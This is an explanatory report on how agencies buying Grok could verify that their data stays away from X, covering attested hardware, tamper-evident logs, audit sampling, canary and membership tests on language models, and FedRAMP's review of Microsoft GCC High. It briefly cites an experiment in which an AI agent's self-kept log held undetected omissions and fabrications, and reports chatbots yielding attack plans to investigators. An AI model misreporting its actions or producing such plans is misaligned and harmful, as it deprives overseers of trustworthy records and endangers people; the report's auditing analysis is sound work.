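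At launch, outsiders could see a published list of measurements of Google's server programs but couldn't inspect the attestations. Google said it planned to allow inspection in later releases.

### What it costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than half.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss in the amount of text a model could handle with the protection on, using an NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip from 2022. The loss shrank as the chip took on more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger gap on the same chip. A 7-billion-parameter model produced 17.7% more text without the protection, and a 30-billion-parameter model produced 21.1% more. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word when the protection was on. *EnclaveX*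 (2026) reports a loss of 35 to 63% on the newer H200.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, convincingly explain much of the spread. The chip does its arithmetic as fast as before, but encrypting the traffic between chips and the instructions that the main processor sends to the graphics chip causes delays. In a test program that sent about 180 instructions for each step, the protected version took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one. When they bundled the instructions into one, it took only 4% longer. A well-configured server running a 229-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 to 3% of its performance, while unadapted standard software could lose 30 to 40%. Their company, Confidential AI, sells these services, so it benefits from a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine.

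The slowdown from this protection also depends on how a provider uses its chips. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. The unprotected system handled 45 to 70% more work, mainly because the protected one had to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. A provider that keeps one popular model running all day would avoid most of that slowdown.

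None of these tests covers a leading model spread over several servers, and Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect. But a careful provider could probably run a large model for business customers with only a modest slowdown, so speed alone is a weak reason not to offer the protection.

### What attestation leaves to trust

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker. A manufacturer could build in a hidden way to extract data from the chip, or certify a fake one, and Meta's design paper treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope. For someone worried about X, trusting the chip maker instead is still better. AMD and NVIDIA have no obvious use for an agency's price ceiling, although SpaceX is a large NVIDIA customer. The benefit is much smaller when the group makes its own chips, as Google does.

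Physical access also weakens the protection. In 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server and attach equipment to its memory may be able to defeat the safeguards in current processors. A remote administrator can't do that, but the owner of the building can send someone in. SpaceX runs its own data centres, so attested hardware would protect a Grok customer better if it were in another company's building.

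The protected software can also send data out if its developers wrote it to, and they may have a legitimate reason. For example, OpenAI's system for detecting misuse leaves the content under the customer's control. According to OpenAI, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. An agency might accept that but object if Grok's software reported the subject of each question. The agency would first have to know what the software sends, and attestation helps with that only if someone has read the code.

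Software also changes often. Meta rebuilds the base software for Private Processing every week, and each build has a new measurement. Few customers could review a new version that often, so they would depend on the log and on whichever researchers were watching it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with handling incidents and appeals.

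### Can a business buy it?

By the end of November 2026, no leading developer was selling its best models to businesses or governments this way at full scale from its own cloud. OpenAI was the furthest along. It presented Private Inference at its developer conference on September 29 and began testing it with a small group of customers on November 25 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The service uses attested hardware to keep prompts and answers from OpenAI itself. OpenAI still called it an alpha (early test) version and had not published a price (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*).

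In September, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings to the customer, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the content. Anthropic doesn't charge for it and was aiming for general availability later in the autumn. As 凤凰网 describes it, the arrangement covers storage and monitoring. A customer would still have to trust whoever runs the servers that process the prompt.

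Google sells a version of Gemini that runs in customers' own data centres and uses confidential computing. The customer already controls the building, so the hardware probably does more to protect Google's model from the customer than to protect the customer's data from Google.

Buyers who can accept a less capable model have more choice. The Canadian developer Cohere sells attested access to its models through Model Vault, and plans to publish the software that runs them so that auditors can confirm it doesn't record or leak data. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* lists only open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and customers can check each response against an attestation report.

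None of these services includes Grok. If SpaceXSI offered attested hardware, the procurement officer's agency would need to ask who owned the building it was in, who could read the software, and whether Grok could still search X from inside it.

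## What can logs, audits and planted test data detect?

Nobody sells Grok on attested hardware, so an agency that wants to know whether anyone at X has seen its procurement officer's draft has to rely on SpaceXSI's records, auditors who examine them, or its own tests. These methods are fairly good at catching careless staff and badly configured software, but much worse at catching a few deliberate transfers that a manager has approved.

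### Who opened the file, and who keeps the record

A useful audit log entry records the person or program that opened the draft, the person's employer, the exact file, the time, the reason (usually a support ticket or case number) and the destination of any copy. In the SpaceX group, the employer field would distinguish a SpaceXSI engineer from a colleague at X with the same access rights, though a company with no affiliates would hardly need it. The destination is the hardest field to fill, because a storage system can record that an engineer read a file but not that she then photographed the screen.

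According to the security measures in its data processing addendum, SpaceXSI monitors access to User Content at several points, collects the records in one central system and alerts its security team to unusual activity. These measures are sensible, but the addendum gives customers no right to see the logs, and the security team works for the company whose conduct would be in question.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm whose AI agent sends emails and keeps its own log. The agent's log lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four. Someone reading only the agent's log would have no reason to suspect a fourth. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. A tamper check on that log detected none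 of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

For Grok, the second record would have to come from someone Elon Musk doesn't control. An independent company that held the agency's encryption key could log every request to decrypt a stored conversation. If Grok ran on Amazon's cloud, Amazon could log the traffic leaving it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that relying on CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, still requires trusting Amazon, which is no help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Amazon normally wouldn't be a party to a dispute with SpaceX.

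### Chained hashes and hash trees

Engineers can at least make it hard to rewrite a log undetected. They use hashes, short codes computed from data that change completely if a single letter of the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody at SpaceXSI edited entry 500 to remove an X employee's name, its hash would change and entry 501 would no longer match. The editor could hide this by recomputing every later hash, unless an outsider had already saved one of them.

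Checking one entry in a chain means working through all the entries after it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes the check much quicker. The log's keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. Suppose a log has eight entries and SpaceXSI wants to show the agency that entry 3 is among them. It hands over the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The agency hashes entry 3, combines the result with these hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

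Proving that an entry is in a log of eight takes three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. SpaceXSI could therefore show that an entry is in a log of about a billion (2³⁰) with 30 hashes, which total 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The agency would learn nothing useful about other customers' entries, because it would see only hashes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) presents a design for such a tree, meant for a log-keeper that nobody trusts. Auditors ask the keeper to prove that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. Web security already relies on this idea. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that anyone can check on the companies issuing them.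 SpaceXSI could keep its access log private and publish only the tree's root every hour.

None of this shows that SpaceXSI logged every access. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that approves or refuses actions by AI agents and logs each decision in a hash chain. When Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them permanently and then crashed it, the log lost seven decisions over five runs. Every chain still passed its check, because removing the newest entries from a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

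Shaw's normal configuration saved the record first and gave no answer if it couldn't. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of failure and 155,946 requests, no decision went out without a record. SpaceXSI could apply the same rule to staff access by having the storage system release the draft only after saving the log entry. Shaw's test system handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer on a laptop, far more than people would need to access one agency's files. The rule would prevent failures from losing entries, but SpaceXSI would still control the storage system and could build a way around it.

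Zhao shows with a short proof that one authentic record of an improper transfer can disprove a claim that none took place, but that an auditor can support the claim only with an independent record that would have shown any transfer. No number of valid hashes from SpaceXSI can replace that record.

### Access records that customers can read

Some providers show customers part of the log. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Access Transparency* describes a log of what Google's staff do with customers' content in certain services, for example when they work on a support ticket or investigate an outage. If the procurement officer's agency saw that an engineer had opened a file in a week with no support ticket or outage, it could ask Google about that entry. Customers can also copy the entries into their own security software, where Google can't change them later.

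*Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases in which Google makes no log entry. Google makes none if the law forbids it to tell the customer, or if the customer's own permission settings let the employee in, though another log can record that access. It also makes none for access that doesn't target customer data, such as when staff query the average size of records in a database holding several customers' content. This last exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out much of the work that produces statistics, which are one way information could reach an affiliate. The log also covers actions by personnel, so a program that copied files to another part of the group every night might not appear in it.

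SpaceXSI's addendum includes no equivalent. A customer could ask for one in a negotiated contract, and could also ask to be told who employs each person who opened a file.

### What a random sample catches

Auditors rarely read a whole log. Suppose SpaceXSI's staff open business customers' content 200,000 times a year, and an auditor checks 300 of those accesses at random. If 1% of accesses are improper, the chance that all 300 are proper is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one improper access.

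If only 0.01% of accesses are improper, the probability that a sample of 300 includes at least one falls to 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, about 3%. That is still 20 improper accesses a year, enough to read every offer in a satellite competition. The auditor would need to check about 30,000 accesses to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. If a SpaceX bid manager opened one file once, a sample of 300 would have a 0.15% chance of including that access.

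A clean sample also doesn't rule out improper access. If 300 sampled accesses are all proper, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the total are improper, which in this example could still be almost 2,000. This assumes the auditor recognises every improper access in the sample. If half of the improper accesses carry a plausible reason such as "database maintenance", the chance of catching at least one when 1% are improper drops from 95% to about 78%.

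If the log records each employee's company and each copy's destination, a script could read all 200,000 entries in seconds and list every one in which the employee worked for X or the copy went to X's network. An auditor should do this first, then use the random sample for the remaining entries. The script would miss a SpaceXSI engineer who opened the draft under a genuine ticket and then described it to a colleague at X, and neither method can find an access that is missing from the log.

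### What auditors examine, and who pays them

Business customers who ask how a provider protects data often receive a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add confidentiality, privacy, availability or the accuracy of processing. For a Type I report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year, which makes Type II much more useful.

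SOC 2 has the same weakness as FedRAMP on affiliates, because the auditor tests whether the provider follows its own rules. If those rules require a manager to approve each access to customer content, the auditor checks a sample of accesses, often a few dozen, for approvals, and would pass access by X's investigators if a manager had approved it.

| Check | What the examiner looks at | Who pays | Affiliates |
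|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls in the system that the provider describes | Provider | In scope only if the provider includes them |
| FedRAMP assessment | Required controls inside the authorization boundary | Usually the provider | Outside systems, unless the boundary includes them |
| Document request under SpaceXSI's addendum | Existing reports, or a summary if SpaceXSI prefers | SpaceXSI, for the original audits | No specific right to ask about them |
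| Inspection by the customer's own auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the customer | In scope only if the contract names them |

If an affiliate runs part of the service, such as a data centre, the provider can include the affiliate's controls in its SOC 2 report or leave them out and state what it assumes the affiliate does. An affiliate that only receives data need not appear in the report at all. The outside assessments required by X's Federal Trade Commission order concern X's treatment of its own users, so they also won't show Grok's business customers whether their data is kept apart.

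A provider that pays its auditor can choose a different one next year. Accounting firms have licences and reputations to protect, so this probably leads to few false reports. It is likely to have a bigger effect on the audit's scope, because the provider decides what to have audited and neither the provider nor the auditor has an interest in adding X.

SpaceXSI also hires an outside firm every year for penetration testing, in which the firm tries to break into its systems. These tests are good evidence about how well the company keeps intruders out, but not about whether its managers share files, because managers don't need to break in to do that.

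A large customer could ask for an audit of one specific claim. Zhao argues that anyone making such a claim should name the policy, the period and actions it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We keep your data separate from X" specifies none of these. An auditor could instead use the hosting company's traffic records and the outside key holder's log to test the claim that, between January and March, no User Content from the agency's account reached any system that X's employees can use. Zhao allows three verdicts (supported, contradicted and undecidable). If the verdict is undecidable, the auditor must name the missing record, so the customer would know what to demand in the next contract.

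### Planting a string to detect training

Training is the only data path that a customer can test without seeing the provider's records, because the trained model may contain evidence. The customer plants a canary, a unique string that nobody could guess, in its data and later checks whether the model shows signs of having been trained on it.

The agency would generate 1,001 random strings in the same format, say a nine-digit reference number, and pick one by lot. It would put that number in the documents it sends to Grok and hold back the other 1,000. When a new version of Grok came out, the agency would obtain the probability the model assigns to each string. If SpaceXSI hadn't trained on the documents, the planted number would have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of ranking first. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024)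 proves the general rule that if the customer counts any place in the top *k* as a hit, the chance of wrongly accusing the developer is at most *k* divided by the number of strings.

The rule holds only if the choice is random and the planted string doesn't spread elsewhere, such as to a public website from which the developer could have collected it. The agency should also lodge its choice with a neutral party beforehand, so that SpaceXSI can't argue that the agency chose the string after the test. If the agency repeats the test on 50 models with new strings, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 5%.

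The agency learns much less from a test that fails to recover planted data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in fine-tuning data, the material a developer uses to adjust a finished model. This kind of training corrects the model's answers but doesn't train it to predict the user's prompt. When the code appeared only in the answer, the model had to memorise it, and after 16 repetitions the typical code ranked first among all 10,000 possibilities. When the code also appeared in the prompt, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 repetitions, the typical code ranked no better than about 4,350th once the researchers removed it from the prompt, only slightly better than chance.

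An agency would be in the worse of these positions, because anything it wants Grok to write in an answer usually has to be in the prompt. SpaceXSI could break its promise, fine-tune Grok on the agency's conversations, and still pass the agency's test. The same result is somewhat reassuring about leaks, because a model that has only learned to copy a price ceiling from the prompt is unlikely to reveal it to someone else.

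Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the reading for one canary changed with its place in the training run and with the other canaries around it. In the Google study *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) got stronger signals from canaries made of odd but readable text than from the older kinds they tested. They also detected canaries indirectly, by training a second model on text that the first had written. This matters because SpaceXSI might give X artificial examples that it regards as harmless, though the model that generated them had seen customer data.

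Most of these tests need the model's scores, and commercial services don't always give customers scores for text they choose. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by hiding pairs of invisible characters in documents (*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*). If a model has trained on the documents, a prompt containing the first half of a pair makes it produce the second. With 40 to 60 marked documents among 1,000, they detected 96.7% of the marks and had no false alarms in more than 100,000 prompts with marks they hadn't planted. But they tested fine-tuning on whole documents, and a developer who knows about the marks can remove them with a simple filter.

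Detection also suffers when a developer trains on rewritten versions of the data, as *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) describes. But *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports useful detection even after full paraphrasing, using canaries that steer the model towards particular topics instead of particular words.

Developers could make the test easier to run by giving mathematical proof of a model's scores without revealing its weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to a fixed set of weights. The auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves what score the model gave it. One proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, so scoring 1,001 strings one at a time would take about a day and a half, and probably longer for leading models, which are much larger. The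 proof shows that the score came from the committed model, but the agency would still need some way to know that X wasn't running a different one.

### Why guessing after the fact is weak proof

Most customers plant no test data and start to worry later. They could use a membership test, which tries to infer from a model's scores whether it trained on a particular text. But the officer's draft might be highly predictable to Grok either because Grok trained on it or because government contracts resemble one another and thousands are public. To tell which, the agency would need a copy of Grok trained on everything except the draft. Zhang and colleagues argue that without such a copy, nobody can calculate how often the test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on a text.

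Researchers can build such a copy for small open models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose makers publish their data and methods. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly put one document from each pair into the training data. They then compared their model with the published version, which had trained on the same data without the inserted documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, and a refined version caught 8.8%. For papers that the model saw several times, the researchers caught most between four and eight exposures.

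At these rates, a single flagged draft is weak evidence that the draft was used in training. Suppose SpaceXSI had trained once on 100 of an agency's 1,000 drafts, and the agency could run the main test under the same ideal conditions. The test would flag about 4 of the 100 used drafts and about 9 of the 900 unused ones, so a flagged draft would more likely be unused than used.

Collections are easier to detect than single documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection when they could compare it with their twin model. They needed 87 pairs when they had only the checkpoint from before that training stage. An agency has neither a twin model nor an earlier checkpoint for Grok, and tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership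 Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models for a similar purpose. Under typical training conditions they still scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Canaries and membership tests can't detect uses of customer data that don't involve training. If an investigator at X reads the draft, or a SpaceX bid manager copies out the price ceiling, no model changes. An advertising system that uses only the subject of a conversation leaves no planted string to find, and statistics about an agency's use of Grok don't contain the planted number. The agency could invent a supplier, give it a web address and watch for visitors. This might expose someone who read about the supplier and looked it up, but it wouldn't detect a reader who never visited the site.

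### Proof when the provider has deleted everything

ZDR leaves an auditor no stored conversations to examine, but the auditor can still test whether the system currently deletes prompts. They could send prompts containing a unique string through an ordinary ZDR account, wait an hour, and search SpaceXSI's storage, logs, backups and crash reports for it. The test works best if SpaceXSI can't tell which account belongs to the auditor. If the search finds nothing, it shows that the system deleted those prompts on that day. This is good evidence that the routine process works, but poor evidence that SpaceXSI made no exception for a particular customer. If Grok ran on attested hardware, the attestation would also provide lasting evidence of which software had handled each prompt.

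The ordinary service has a milder version of the same conflict. According to SpaceXSI's addendum, when a customer requests deletion, SpaceXSI deletes login data and billing information as well as prompts and answers, typically within 30 days. An agency that suspects a leak should therefore ask for its records before asking SpaceXSI to delete anything.

One remedy is for SpaceXSI to delete the draft but keep a log entry showing which employee opened which file and when. The entry could identify the file by its hash, which the agency could match against its own copy. But hashes of short texts are easy to reverse by guessing. If a file contained only a price, someone could hash every plausible amount until one matched. It would be safer to use a random reference number that the agency attached to each prompt. Either way, the entries would add to the usage records, which already reveal when an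 office is busy, and would not show what the employee did after opening the file.

The customer can also keep the full record itself. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) describes how Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, sends prompts to outside model developers that agree to retain nothing. Salesforce can store the prompt, the data added to it and the answer in the customer's own account for as long as the customer chooses. An agency with such a record would know what it had exposed, which would help it estimate a loss or bring a claim. But it would also have a second store of sensitive text to protect from hackers and produce in lawsuits. The record would show only what went to the model developer and what came back.

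To check SpaceXSI's access records, the agency could require the company to copy each entry to the agency's own storage as it is written, then compare the entries with the outside key holder's log. If that log contained a request to unlock a conversation and SpaceXSI had sent no matching entry, that would be strong evidence of an unrecorded access. The comparison works only while there are stored conversations to unlock. An agency that chose ZDR would have no key holder's log to compare and would be relying on SpaceXSI's software to have deleted the draft.

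## How well do government reviewers check these claims?

Most agencies will never compare SpaceXSI's logs with an outside key holder's. They rely on FedRAMP review by the assessor, the sponsoring agency and FedRAMP's own staff. The fullest public account of these checks in practice is Dudley and Burke's (2026) *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, written for ProPublica. It draws on internal documents and interviews to reconstruct how FedRAMP came to authorize Microsoft's GCC High although its reviewers said they could not see how the service protected data.

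### How FedRAMP authorized GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software, including Exchange email and Teams, for agencies and defence contractors that handle sensitive data. The Justice Department wanted it partly because the department's rules, unless waived, allowed only US citizens to work on its systems. Microsoft hired an assessor, and the department did its own evaluation. Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The application reached FedRAMP that April.

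FedRAMP's reviewers first asked for data flow diagrams, which show the servers that data passes through and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Such a diagram would also show any path to an affiliate. Microsoft said that drawing one for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked for Exchange alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where encryption starts and stops. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked the detail the reviewers wanted.

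Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this information. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the drawings and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". His complaint had some merit, because an unwritten standard is hard to meet. But two people who helped build Microsoft's government services said the company's engineers had struggled to map its products, which are built on decades-old code.

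In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Chinese hackers had recently stolen officials' email from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized, and Conrad believed the White House would support him.

The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. At a meeting that December, Rogers sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work, while Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept what the assessor and the department had already found. By then GCC High had spread to other agencies. Defence contractors had also bought it, because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them.

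Pete Waterman, who became FedRAMP's permanent director in 2024, gave the review to a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and asked Microsoft for other evidence. The team finished reviewing only Exchange and Teams, found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still recommended approval, because a refusal would affect agencies already using the service. It judged an authorization with conditions to be "better value". FedRAMP issued one on December 26, 2024, with a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

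Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it the team's findings, that it has met the conditions, and that its cloud products satisfy federal requirements. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, told Dudley and Burke that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. The cover report met that standard. The White House had set a higher standard in a 2024 memorandum, which calls for a programme able to "analyze and validate" providers' security claims.

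One of the unknown risks came to light in 2025, when Justice officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft's digital escort arrangement, with its engineers in China, had also covered GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, though it says it told officials about them before 2020. If the department's account is right, three layers of review missed an arrangement that the department's citizenship rule was supposed to prevent.

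### Why the reviewers gave way

FedRAMP's main power is to refuse, and by 2024 a refusal would have hurt the agencies more than the company. Rogers had her own reason to want an approval, because if hackers broke into a service that FedRAMP had turned down, she would be the official who had chosen it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hire and her decisions on GCC High.

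The assessors had doubts that their official reports did not convey. A former reviewer said the two firms Microsoft hired in turn, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that getting enough information for a proper assessment was "difficult to impossible". FedRAMP had encouraged private warnings because it knew a firm might not want to criticise a paying client in writing. Coalfire declined to answer questions. Kratos stands by its recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. GSA says that payment by the provider creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that they should put problems in their formal findings.

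Without that private channel, FedRAMP might not have known how little the assessors could see. But an agency that read only the official assessment still would not have known. Such an agency could also miss an assessor's doubts about a connection between Grok and X if the assessor mentioned them only by telephone.

Dudley and Burke report that FedRAMP also has few staff left after the Trump administration's cuts, so it has to accept most of what assessors and agencies send it. FedRAMP counts 144 authorizations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, which cleared its backlog. Spending 480 hours on each, as its staff did on the first attempt at GCC High, would have taken about 69,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for some 35 reviewers.

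The agencies are not well placed to make up for this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and rated continuous monitoring as fully in place for only three (*Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data*, 2026). Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan, but they did not always read the reports that providers sent them. Eight systems can't represent the whole government, but GAO had also found in 2023 that none of four other agencies fully followed its recommended practices for the cloud systems it checked. One of those four was the Agriculture Department, which is now sponsoring Grok.

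### Does 20x fix this?

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. GCC High is also evidence for a central programme, because FedRAMP's reviewers noticed the missing material after Justice had approved the service. If Justice's approval had been final, other agencies would have had no cover report to read.

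FedRAMP also has some leverage over providers after approval. In July 2026 it emailed the security contact for every certified service, and 652 of 662 services responded. FedRAMP (2026) published the names of the ten that had not, including products from Accenture and CGI, and gave them until August 4 to submit a plan or lose their certification. A company could pass this simple test and still misdescribe its data flows. But providers can't act on warnings they don't read, and FedRAMP was willing to name large contractors.

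The 2026 rules do more to address the problem that GCC High exposed. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors on both routes to inspect the safeguards themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate. They may not rely on documents or screenshots, so a white paper on encryption strategy would not be enough. Assessors must also report failures and disputes in a summary, which the provider must include in its certification package without changing the meaning. In its guidance, FedRAMP tells assessors to keep enough distance from the provider to challenge its claims.

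Under these rules, the provider still chooses, hires and pays the assessor. It can ask FedRAMP to do the assessment instead, but FedRAMP describes this as "extremely rare". Assessors now have a clearer duty to write down concerns like those Coalfire and Kratos reportedly raised in private, but they still have the same commercial reason to soften them.

Rev5, the older route that Grok is taking, has another gap that matters for affiliates. Even for Class D, the list of controls that must be assessed every year omits AC-4, which governs where data may travel, and CA-3, which covers connections to other systems. FedRAMP prefers that providers include every control each year, but it requires these two only once every three years. SpaceXSI could add a connection to X soon after an assessor had checked these controls, and the next mandatory check would be almost three years away. The yearly test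 of boundary protection or an agency that reads change notices might catch the connection sooner.

The newer 20x route avoids this gap because the yearly assessment covers all of its Key Security Indicators. It may also reduce the problem of dependence, because it needs no sponsoring agency. FedRAMP can therefore judge a service before any department has moved its email there, when refusing would cause little disruption. In the first pilot, FedRAMP initially approved 12 of 26 submissions and approved more later, which suggests that it was not passing everything immediately.

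20x does more than speed up approvals, but the speed brings risks. Will reports that nearly 100 products had begun the process by November 2026 and that FedRAMP wants to certify thousands. Automated checks make this feasible with a small staff, but a person still has to ask whether the approved settings should let data reach X, and the programme has few people to do it. GSA says the agency using the product should ask, but officials in GAO's sample did not always read their providers' reports.

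Government agencies seem to use Grok little, so they can still easily refuse it. Reuters reviewed more than 400 examples of AI use in the government's 2025 inventory that named a supplier, and only three involved xAI or Grok. The inventory excludes the Pentagon, and the records are patchy. The Agriculture Department said it was proud to sponsor Grok, but three of its technology staff told Reuters they didn't know of anyone there using it. A sponsor that hardly uses a product also has less reason to study the plan closely.

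The discount may change that. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the government's cheap AI deals with Microsoft's earlier offer of "free" security upgrades and warns agencies that such offers aren't really free. A 42-cent subscription could become very expensive to leave once an agency's staff have built their work around it.

### Use before approval

None of these checks applies if officials start using a tool without waiting for them. In May 2025, Reuters reported in *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in US government, raising conflict concerns* that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using a customised Grok to analyse government data. Two people said that DOGE staff had also told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, which the department had not approved.

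A Homeland Security spokesperson denied part of this, saying that "DOGE hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products", according to the entry in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). The denial doesn't address whether anybody used Grok. The same entry records that in May the department cut off staff access to all commercial AI tools, after it suspected employees of using them improperly with sensitive data.

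Reuters could not establish which data DOGE had put into Grok or how it had set up the system. The set-up matters because xAI had taken over X's parent company two months earlier, so any data sent to xAI's servers went to a company that owned a social network. If DOGE instead ran a copy on government machines, the data may never have left them.

A congressional letter published by Representative Beyer's office describes a worse arrangement. It cites press reports that a DOGE staffer who also worked for SpaceX built an assistant for his colleagues on xAI's Grok-2 model and hosted it on his own website. If the reports are right, a SpaceX employee controlled the site DOGE staff used to reach the tool, and no assessor had defined the system's boundary.

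GAO spent 18 months auditing DOGE's access to data at six agencies, but could not establish how far that access extended or whether staff followed security rules (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). Four of the agencies gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit at all (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). Homeland Security was not among the six, but if Congress's auditor can't get records from an agency, a supplier's customers should not expect to get them through a public inquiry.

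Homeland Security has since given itself more room for exceptions. Wilkinson (2026) explains in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the department's October 2026 policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including bans on particular uses. The waiver covers the department's own rules and should not affect FedRAMP's, but one official can now exempt an unapproved tool from the internal rules.

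### The objections to Grok

Much of the criticism of Grok in government concerns its answers, including its antisemitic posts of July 2025, its false claims about historical events, and its willingness to advise on murder and terrorist attacks. These are reasons to doubt Grok's advice, and they would apply even to a copy on a sealed network from which no data could reach X. GAO investigators also got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

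Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has raised both kinds of concern. In May 2025 she asked the Pentagon how it would keep government data out of commercial AI training, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Warren Presses Pentagon on Competitive AI Contracts* (2025). Her letter did not name Grok. PYMNTS also notes that the White House's April 2025 procurement guidance excluded defence and national security uses. The guidance's training ban therefore may not protect military data.

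Senator Elizabeth Warren's September 2025 letter about the Pentagon's award to xAI of a contract worth up to $200 million came closest to the problem of common ownership. Warren wrote that nothing indicated the contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use data about national security and about his competitors, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), from her office. In the five questions that her office highlighted, she asked about Musk's part in the award, the scope of the work, the plans for Grok and who would answer for failures, but she did not ask to see the contract's terms on data.

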